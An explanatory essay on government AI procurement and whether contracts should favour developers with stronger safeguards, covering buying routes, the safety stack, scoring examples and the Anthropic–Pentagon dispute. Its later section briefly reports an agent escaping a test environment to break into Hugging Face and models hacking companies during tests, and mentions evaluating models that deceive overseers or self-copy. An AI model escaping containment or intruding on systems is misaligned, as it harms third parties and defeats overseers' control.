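# Whether governments should prefer AI developers with stronger safety standards when they buy AI

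## How governments buy AI and what a safety preference would mean

Governments buy general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for tasks ranging from summarising documents to analysing intelligence and planning military operations. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable of these models. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, sell to the US government. They differ in how they test their models, what they train the models to refuse and what they forbid their customers to do. A safety preference is any rule or practice in government buying that favours developers with stronger safeguards.

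People who disagree about whether governments should prefer AI developers with stronger safety standards often have different kinds of purchases in mind. An agency that orders a chatbot from a federal catalogue has almost no say over the terms, while a military office that negotiates a prototype has a great deal.

### Routes to a purchase

The main rulebook for US federal contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). An agency that buys directly from a developer usually does so under FAR Part 12, which treats an AI model as ordinary commercial software. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the developer's standard terms are therefore the starting point. These terms include the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers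 may not do with its models. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the developer has to agree and often wants something in return. Under FAR Part 15, the two sides can negotiate tailored terms on usage, data, transparency and governance, but the procedure is slow and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

Governments that buy directly from a developer may also do so without competition, and a safety preference cannot affect the choice when only one developer is considered. In October 2026 the US health department planned a six-month contract for Claude with no rival bids, to keep a service running while it arranged a longer-term purchase. Two procurement lawyers doubted the justification in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, one because the department had managed without Claude earlier in the year.

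Agencies that take the catalogue route buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies can use. Its Multiple Award Schedule offers commercial products at pre-negotiated prices. In November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI) listed Claude at 40 percent off usage charges and ChatGPT at 50 percent off. Google's Gemini cost 47 cents per agency and xAI's Grok 42 cents. Agencies are bound by the terms GSA negotiated with the developer and generally cannot override them.

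Governments also get AI models inside other companies' products. Claude reached the military's classified networks partly through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the contractor Palantir runs. Palantir held the government contract and had a separate commercial agreement with Anthropic. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that in such layered deals, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how people use the model in the field. The contractor also has a say in which model its product uses. Palantir's chief executive said in March 2026 that its products would probably work with other companies' models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). A more ordinary example is an AI feature that a software company adds to an office software licence. An agency that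 dislikes the AI terms would have to renegotiate the whole licence, which agencies seldom do.

The loosest arrangement is the "other transaction", a binding agreement that is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant. The FAR does not automatically apply to it, but fiscal law and procurement integrity rules do, and Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions* guide warns officials that these are not "anything goes" instruments. The parties can write their own terms on intellectual property, data, payment, permitted uses and disputes. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used other transactions for awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

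The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on documents the outlet sued to obtain, reports that all four companies agreed to share information with the Pentagon and to run exercises forecasting the risks of their own future models. A February 2026 amendment with OpenAI added company engineers to work alongside military staff. It also had a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that guardrails are negotiable with each company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

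On this route, the Pentagon can follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition if it chose the prototype's developer competitively and wrote the possibility into the original agreement, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*. A buyer who wants safety to affect the choice has to raise it at the prototype stage, because there may be no further competition by the time large sums are at stake.

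### The safety stack

The safeguards around a model are together called the safety stack. Most are technical, and some are written terms. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. Customers can try to bargain over this layer. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found contract text in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the language and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

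Filters are programs separate from the model that read requests and answers and block some of them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes classifiers, a kind of filter, which the company runs and updates itself. In monitoring, staff or software watch over a longer period for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as a series of innocent-looking coding questions that together enable a break-in. OpenAI employees with security clearances do some of this work in the Pentagon deployment. Access control determines who can use the model and from where. OpenAI offers the Pentagon its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). The last layer is security, which protects the model from theft and the customer's data from intruders. FedRAMP, the federal security authorisation for cloud services, covers part of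 this layer.

How the buyer runs the model determines how many of these layers remain. The developer controls filters, monitoring and access only while it, or a cloud company acting for it, operates the system. In May 2026 the Pentagon also signed a deal to use Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are open. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that users can inspect and modify them. An agency that runs an open model on its own machines chooses its own filters and can remove the model's refusals through further training. A careful agency may want that control, but the safeguards are then its own and provide little evidence about the developer.

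The safety stack can also conflict with the contract. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. Tillipman finds nothing in the published text that establishes which provision prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. In the abstract of *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026), she suggests that control of the deployment may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written prohibitions Anthropic had asked for.

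### Whom the safeguards protect, and whom they restrict

Some safeguards protect third parties from the model and from people who misuse it. The clearest example is refusing to help with a biological weapon. Another is rules against malware. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) lists malware and cyberattacks among the risks of models that can act on a computer. A government gives up little by accepting these safeguards and may want them, since an intruder or a reckless employee can misuse an agency's account as easily as a private one.

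Other safeguards restrict the buyer, in this case the government. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions like "social credit", even though these uses might be lawful. An any-lawful-use term counters such restrictions by letting the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits.

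The positions divide over restrictions on how the buyer may use the AI. A contract clause that bans surveillance uses can be described both as a check on the state that the law does not yet provide and as a private company overruling an elected government. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026 over two such restrictions, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons.

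The same safeguard can protect the public and restrict the buyer. A rule against breaking into computers, for example, protects the public from criminals but also restricts a military cyber unit acting under lawful orders. Developers deal with this by tailoring their rules to the customer. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) says the company may let carefully selected government entities use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, while its other restrictions stay in place. A tender that awards points for "safety" therefore has to specify which safeguards earn them. Counting only protection of third parties would remove much of the political dispute.

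### Four forms of preference

A government can write a safety preference as a condition of eligibility, a scored criterion, a contract clause or an exclusion.

A condition of eligibility is a test that a bidder must pass before the buyer considers the rest of its offer. One already exists for security: GSA tells agencies that cloud providers must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) proposes another, under which US states would not award or renew a contract unless the vendor supplied a fact sheet on its AI system.

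When safety is a scored criterion, the buyer gives marks for it and weighs them against a bid's other merits. The buyer must therefore be free to pay more for a better product. According to *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, federal rules generally steered buyers towards the lowest qualifying bid, even for information technology until December 2018.

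A contract clause binds the winning bidder after the award. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause GSA brought into force in October 2026, for example, gives contractors at most 72 hours to report security incidents that may affect government data. Any bidder can sign such a clause, so it favours the stronger developer only indirectly, because a company that already has the safeguards can comply cheaply. Security clauses are also uncommon. In state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, the Federation of American Scientists found that 77 percent of provisions were standard boilerplate and 3.0 percent dealt with cybersecurity.

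An exclusion bars a supplier by name. Two US statutes allow this on grounds of supply-chain risk, as National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* explains. One covers Pentagon contracts, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), applies across federal agencies. A company that fails an eligibility test can fix the problem and bid again, whereas an excluded company has to wait for officials to change their minds or for a court to overrule them. An exclusion does not necessarily favour safety. In 2026, officials tried to exclude Anthropic, complaining that it was too restrictive.

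The form of a safety preference has to suit the way the government is buying. Scoring requires at least two bidders and a buyer who sets the criteria, so it is no use in a sole-source award and of limited use to an agency ordering on GSA's terms. When the government buys AI through a contractor's platform, it scores the contractor, and the developer's safeguards count only if the tender covers them. An other transaction can include a threshold, a score or a clause if the officials negotiating it ask for one.

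### A worked tender

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, bid to supply an agency with a model that helps staff analyse case files. Evaluators mark each bid out of 100, and a cheaper offer gets a higher mark for price.

| Bidder | Capability | Price | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Birch | 80 | 70 | 90 |

The agency weights capability and price 60 to 40. If it ignores safety, Alder scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86 and Birch scores 76. If it gives safety a share of the total score, capability and price count for less.

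| Weight on safety | Alder | Birch | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0 | 76.0 | Alder |
| 10% | 82.4 | 77.4 | Alder |
| 20% | 78.8 | 78.8 | Tie |
| 30% | 75.2 | 80.2 | Birch |

Alder leads by 10 points on everything except safety and trails by 40 on safety, so it loses only if safety counts for more than 20 percent of the total score. An agency could announce a safety criterion, give it a weight of 10 percent, and still make the same awards it would have made without it.

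The agency could instead set a minimum safety mark. If it rejects every bid below 60, Alder is out and Birch wins even when safety carries no weight in the scoring. If the minimum is 40, both bids pass and the threshold has no effect. A threshold also gives Birch no credit for scoring 90 rather than 60. A weight rewards every extra point, but it lets a bidder offset weak safeguards with a lower price. If Alder cut its price enough to earn 100 marks on price, it would win again at the 30 percent weight, by 80.8 to 80.2.

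The calculation also assumes that the safety marks are accurate. At Alder's original price and with safety weighted at 30 percent, Birch wins by five points. An evaluator who had overrated Birch's safety by 17 marks would therefore have picked the wrong company.

### A safe product or a safe company

Birch's 90 could describe the product or the firm. To assess the product, the agency might ask whether this model, as configured for the case-file tool, leaks personal data or invents facts, and whether staff can catch its mistakes. To assess the firm, it might ask, for example, how well Birch guards its models against theft and whether it has a frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

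A developer's safety standards may not match the safety of the product an agency buys, because developers do not give every customer the same safeguards. OpenAI says that other developers have reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it competes with those companies, but if it is right, a developer's public reputation is a poor guide to what a particular agency receives. A contractor can also put careful filters around a model from a careless developer and sell a sound tool for reading case files.

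A government that wants its spending to reward cautious developers has to judge the whole company, including work unrelated to the contract. This is a much broader judgment for a purchasing office than checking whether a product will keep an agency's own files safe.

Supporters of a safety preference argue that governments should favour developers with stronger safeguards, because this keeps capable systems better protected and rewards the companies that protect them. Others argue that an agency should buy the model that does the job best and leave limits on its use to the law. A third group argues that governments should not use contracts to pressure developers over their safeguards at all, because officials who can reward a company for its safeguards can also punish it for them and dictate its terms.

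## The case for preferring developers with stronger safeguards

Supporters of a safety preference make four arguments, which do not all support the same kind of rule. They argue that a government owes the public a careful choice of supplier, that its contracts can fund safety work that other customers pay too little for, that powerful systems used by officials need good safeguards, and that rewards for safety are easier to enact than mandates.

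### A careful choice by a high-stakes user

Mistakes in military and intelligence work can kill people, and those who bear the consequences have no say in which model the agency buys. *FLI Response to OMB* develops this argument in detail. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent it in 2024 to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. OMB's rules at the time exempted national security systems, but the institute wanted those systems held to standards at least as strict as the civilian ones, partly because secrecy makes outsiders less likely to notice a flaw.

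Under its proposal, an agency would first define the "operational design domain" of the system it wants, meaning the exact function, the users and what is at risk. It would then favour the bids that best reduce the risks it has identified in that domain. After awarding the contract, it would audit the system regularly and penalise anyone who used it for other purposes.

Governments often use purchasing to pursue policy goals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the practice "time-honored and often appropriate", even though it opposes the AI contract terms that GSA drafted this year (EFF 2026). Checks on suppliers' compliance do have to be proportionate to the risk, because they are expensive. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the government sort AI systems by risk and use the categories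 to decide which need a compliance audit.

This argument mainly supports judging the product in its intended use rather than the company behind it. A careful buyer also considers accuracy, because a less capable model with stronger safeguards could be the riskier purchase. An agency can also misuse a model from the safest supplier, for example by treating the model's guesses as findings. The institute's ban on use outside the approved domain addresses that danger, but it applies to the agency and doesn't help it choose between bidders.

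The developer's own practices matter more once the contract is running, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. An agency that tested one version in March depends on the developer's testing and security for the version it uses in June.

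### Safety work that customers underpay

A developer that makes its model safer creates benefits it cannot fully charge for. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how this can happen even when customers want safety. In Tsoy's analysis, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the travel agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. A safer model saves every firm money, but the provider, which has already paid for the training, captures only part of the saving in the negotiation. The provider may therefore do less safety training than would be profitable for the industry as a whole.

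The shortfall can be large. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training of their own. The provider then uses a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the safety data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. Here φ is the provider's share of the bargaining power, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its general safety training carries over to the firms' particular tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider uses a quarter of that amount. Competition, by contrast, pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

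Tsoy considers everyday errors such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. The case for outside payment is probably stronger for catastrophic risks, because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are not the developer's customers and pay it nothing to prevent the harm.

The problem is worse when buyers cannot tell good safeguards from good marketing. Brundage and colleagues point out that careful developers pay for safety work, while less cautious competitors can make similar claims at lower cost. The legal scholar Arbel (2026) adds in *Catalytic Regulation* that when a company shares a safety breakthrough, its competitors can use the research it paid for without charge.

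Arbel proposes "catalytic regulation", which would reward safety instead of punishing its absence. One reward would be a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which drew well-funded drug companies towards rare diseases. Frontier developers also have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to influence how they use their next team of engineers or cluster of chips. As an example of how developers divide these resources, Arbel cites OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave it 1 to 2 percent. Another tax credit would go to customers, and might be worth 10 percent of what they spend on using any model with a safety certificate. Foreign developers could earn the certificate too, much as Korean appliance makers redesigned their products to qualify for US energy-efficiency credits.

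Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for government purchasing. Companies that demonstrated leadership on safety would get priority consideration in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. A presidential medal and a public leaderboard would add prestige. Arbel considers that prestige harder to fake than a tax claim.

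Companies might still pass off ordinary development as safety work. Arbel acknowledges that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. Heponders this and replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so they would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to it. This argument is more convincing for tax credits than for contracts, because a bidder needs only a high safety score and doesn't have to divert any money. If that score rises with capability, the agency ends up counting capability twice.

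A preference can also backfire if it rewards a company's reputation. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, an undated summary of joint work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a model in which developers race to build advanced AI and divide their resources between safety and performance. Subsidies for developers that certify a set level of safety can achieve considerably more, at lower cost, than subsidies that developers may spend only on safety research. But the certificate has to cover the level of safety a developer will reach after it gets the money. If a sponsor picks the companies that already look safer, those companies may become less careful, and the others may take more risks to keep up. A government that awards a contract based on past conduct risks the same response, unless the contract also requires the winner to maintain its safeguards.

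### When a safeguard pays for itself

A developer that cares only about profit will add a safeguard when

extra chance of winning × value of the contract + gain with other customers > cost of the safeguard.

The value of the contract is the profit the developer expects from it. The cost of the safeguard includes any business it drives away. In the following invented example, a company is considering spending $6 million on a team to monitor misuse of its model.

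| Situation | Extra chance of winning | Contract value | Gain with other customers | Total gain | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest preference | 10 points | $50m | $0.5m | $5.5m | No |
| Stronger preference | 15 points | $50m | $0.5m | $8.0m | Yes |
| Modest preference, and other customers also want monitoring | 10 points | $50m | $2.0m | $7.0m | Yes |
| Stronger preference, smaller contract | 15 points | $20m | $0.5m | $3.5m | No |

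How much better safety improves a company's chance of winning depends on how close the bids are. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, with safety at 10 percent of the score, Alder would win without improving its safety at all, even if Birch raised its safety mark from 90 to a perfect 100. If both companies knew this, neither would have a reason to spend anything on safety.

Under a minimum mark of 60, Alder would be certain to lose with its current 50, but gaining 10 marks would win it the contract because it leads on capability and price. Birch would have no reason to improve, and it would lose the contract as soon as Alder reached the minimum. A threshold can therefore raise standards at the weaker company without sending any money to the stronger one. Supporters who want contracts to reward the most careful developer also need safety to count in the scoring.

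Several agencies together can make a safeguard worth its cost to a company when one agency alone cannot. The company pays for its monitoring team once, so if three agencies each offered the modest preference on a separate $50 million contract, its expected gain from the contracts would be $15 million, while the cost would still be $6 million. If every bidder adds the safeguard, none gains an advantage from it, but a company that then dropped it would be at a disadvantage.

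The effect of a government's buying standards on other customers can matter as much as the effect on the government itself. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate ones for federal agencies, and other large buyers began to demand the same documentation. AI safeguards may not spread so easily, because a developer can switch a filter on for one customer and off for another. Security against theft of the model is more likely to spread, because it protects the same model for every customer.

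### Audits and insurance as conditions of sale

Governments cannot reward safeguards they cannot check. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require an independent audit of a developer before buying its AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. Each government would specify which risks the audit must cover, what accreditation the auditor needs and how much assurance the audit must provide. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second, which gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

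Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude such harm from their policies. Insurers must estimate risk to price a policy, and audits give them some of the information they need. Businesses that build products on AI models would then have a financial reason to choose audited ones, so an audited developer would gain private customers as well as the government contract. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, since the risks of developing frontier models are too uncertain to price.

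A safety preference does not directly affect models the government does not buy, and these can also be dangerous. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent running two of the company's models, one an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. An agency that examined only the product it was being offered would have learned little about either risk.

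An audit of the whole company could cover such tests, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at internal use of models, security and decision-making. But the requirement would bind only companies that want to sell to the government. Some developers do not, and others, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling products at all. Brundage and colleagues call purchasing policies a starting point that is "not likely to fully address risks from frontier AI", and describe mandatory audits above some threshold as the more comprehensive approach.

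### Safeguards on the systems officials use

Governments will use powerful AI no matter what any one developer decides, and supporters of a safety preference would rather buy it from a careful company. OpenAI defends its Pentagon agreement in similar terms. It says it wants the people defending the United States to have the best tools, and that running the system in its own cloud lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. The Standard's *OpenAI details layered protections in US defense department pact* quotes the company's claim that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) also says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

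The argument is strongest for safeguards that only an outsider can provide. When a developer runs the model and monitors its use, someone outside the agency has a chance to notice a rogue employee or an intruder. If the agency runs the model alone, it has to police itself. The developer's security also matters, because anyone who steals the model from the company gets the same capabilities the government bought.

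OpenAI's description of its own contract is not independent evidence that the safeguards work, and the contract still allows use for all lawful purposes. No supplier can catch every misuse through monitoring, either. An analyst might ask for a summary and later use it to target someone unlawfully, and nothing in the request would reveal the plan.

A preference that covers only one tender will not protect the public if staff can move sensitive work to an open model with fewer restrictions. The preference would have to apply to every system an agency uses for that kind of work. The agency would also have to score the version it receives, which may have looser safeguards than the public version.

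### Rewards where mandates stall

Arbel argues that incentives suit a government that is hostile to regulation. A senator can vote for a tax credit or a purchasing preference without voting to restrict an American company. Incentives also allow time to learn which safeguards work, and the resulting practices could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in a negligence case.

Arbel goes too far, however, in claiming that procurement incentives impose no compliance costs. Bidders have to pay for the safeguards and the certificate, and a developer that depends on government business may feel it has little choice but to comply. The difference from a mandate is that a company can avoid these costs by giving up the sale.

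In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a more demanding proposal. In a letter to President Trump, it said developers that wanted federal contracts should have to pass a government evaluation before releasing a model. Officials were worried at the time about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker, Godoy reported for Reuters in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

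The rules would apply to any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the previous 12 months on computing power to train frontier models, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliated companies would count together, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting itself up. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred to set the threshold by company rather than by model because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software and computing power around it, and a technical definition of a frontier model could soon be out of date.

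The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group suggested that officials also consider models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves, do AI research on their own or manipulate people.

Enforcement would begin with three steps that the administration could take itself:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models, and its parent agency would develop the tests and the formats for disclosing results.
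2. Agencies would award contracts only to developers that had completed the evaluation and received a "greenlight" for release.
3. Developers would have to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Congress would later create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties. The letter also recommends recusal and transparency rules to protect the reviews from political abuse.

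Some evidence suggests that testing before release helps. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before launch. But a testing requirement alone would hardly distinguish between the main bidders, because Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access to their models, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in the same month. The greenlight could distinguish between them, depending on the standard for earning one, which the letter leaves to CAISI and its parent agency.

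That standard would have to cover safeguards as well as capabilities. A model that can plan a cyberattack may be acceptable behind strict access controls, while a weaker model may be unacceptable without them. Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls checks before release "necessary but insufficient", because unauthorised users gained access to Mythos even though Anthropic had not released it to the public. It therefore wants developers to report serious incidents whether or not the model is on sale.

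President Trump took a milder approach in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026 and the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening rejects stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Developers may volunteer a model for classified tests of its cyber capabilities and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order does not make contracts depend on the result. In *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, Liu (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

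Tillipman expects purchasing to turn this voluntary scheme into a requirement anyway. An agency could give bidders credit for taking part and later make participation a condition of eligibility. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, which began as OMB guidance, became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to the government and eventually became law. The precedent supports the claim that officials can introduce a safety requirement without waiting for Congress. It also means they can do so with little public debate and can introduce other requirements the same way.

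Mandates have advanced in some places. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, but it had not received a committee hearing by mid-September. The executive branch has also compelled a developer to act. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

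The administration has nevertheless continued to favour voluntary measures. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Arbel's political argument therefore holds for Congress so far, but is weaker for the states and for a president willing to use existing powers.

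A preference that rests on an executive order is also easy for the next administration to undo, so Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to work with Congress to write its scheme into law.

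## The case for buying on capability and leaving limits to the law

Many opponents of a safety preference also think that limits on AI belong in law. Until the law changes, they want agencies to buy the most useful model and accept no limits on its use beyond those already in law. The main official statement of this view is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued on 9 January.

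### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to become "AI-first". His memo sets up seven projects. One is for software agents that help plan and run battles. Another is GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Most of the memo is about data, hiring, computing power and the pace of work. The instructions on what suppliers may forbid take up one paragraph near the end.

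In that paragraph Hegseth gives the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Negotiators had demanded the same term from Anthropic since autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The memo extended the demand to every supplier. GSA soon drafted a similar term for civilian contracts, according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*. A law-firm post on LexBlog noted that the Pentagon did not release the wording of its own clause with the memo.

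Hegseth also writes that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman takes this to cover refusals and filters as well as contract terms, which means a developer may have to change its model. The phrase can also be read more narrowly, since a usage policy is a written document, and a developer would then have to change only its contract.

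Hegseth tells buyers to look at more than capability. He names two "primary" criteria for choosing models. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest model to the military within 30 days of its public release, and models must do well on benchmarks for "objectivity", which he wanted within 90 days. In October the Pentagon told contracting officials to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their AI contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may also ask suppliers about training, evaluations and safeguards if the intended use is risky enough. The Pentagon therefore already uses contracts to shape how models behave, and has a form it can use to ask about safety.

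### Who decides how the state acts

Supporters of any-lawful-use terms argue that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, because voters can remove a president and a president can dismiss a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power".

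The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, backed the Pentagon in court. Its chief legal officer, O'Neill (2026), argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

Some of the administration's critics accept much of this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell it which missions to fly. Rozenshtein, a law professor, does not trust this administration to stay within the law and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. He asks readers to imagine a more normal president in 2029, of either party, whose government relies on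 xAI. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, that president should be able to drop the company. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's restrictions because they bind Trump has to consider what other companies might forbid other presidents to do.

The example shows that the government has a right to change suppliers, which Anthropic did not contest. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Rozenshtein concludes that Anthropic may keep its restrictions, the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, and neither can compel the other. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, goes further. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations.

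Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions but thinks the company should not be the one to set them. A new chief executive or board could drop them without asking anyone. Gantt also fears that private limits weaken the demand for legal ones. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about how the administration wants to use AI, and Congress would have felt less pressure to act. As a precedent, Gantt cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI.

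That history shows that exposure can lead to legislation, but not that Congress would have moved more slowly if a supplier had refused to help with the spying. In 2026, a supplier's refusal brought the issue to public attention.

The argument from democratic authority is strong against terms that a vendor imposes on an unwilling government. But it is no reason for elected officials to ignore safety when they choose a vendor, because a government that gives bidders credit for good safeguards is making the decision itself. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what developers must build into them, which would amount to a safety preference written by legislators.

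### A supplier's limits in an emergency

In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael repeated his version in a declaration to the court.

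Michael's broader complaint does not depend on who is right about that conversation. He says that when he put a series of scenarios to Anthropic, it offered an exception for hypersonic missiles and then another for drone swarms. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as saying he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. A list of exceptions covers only the uses its negotiators thought of. In Michael's missile scenario, the military has 90 seconds to respond, which is too little time to find out whether an unforeseen use is allowed.

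After a military raid in Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight". Claude was then the only model authorised for classified work, so the Pentagon had no alternative.

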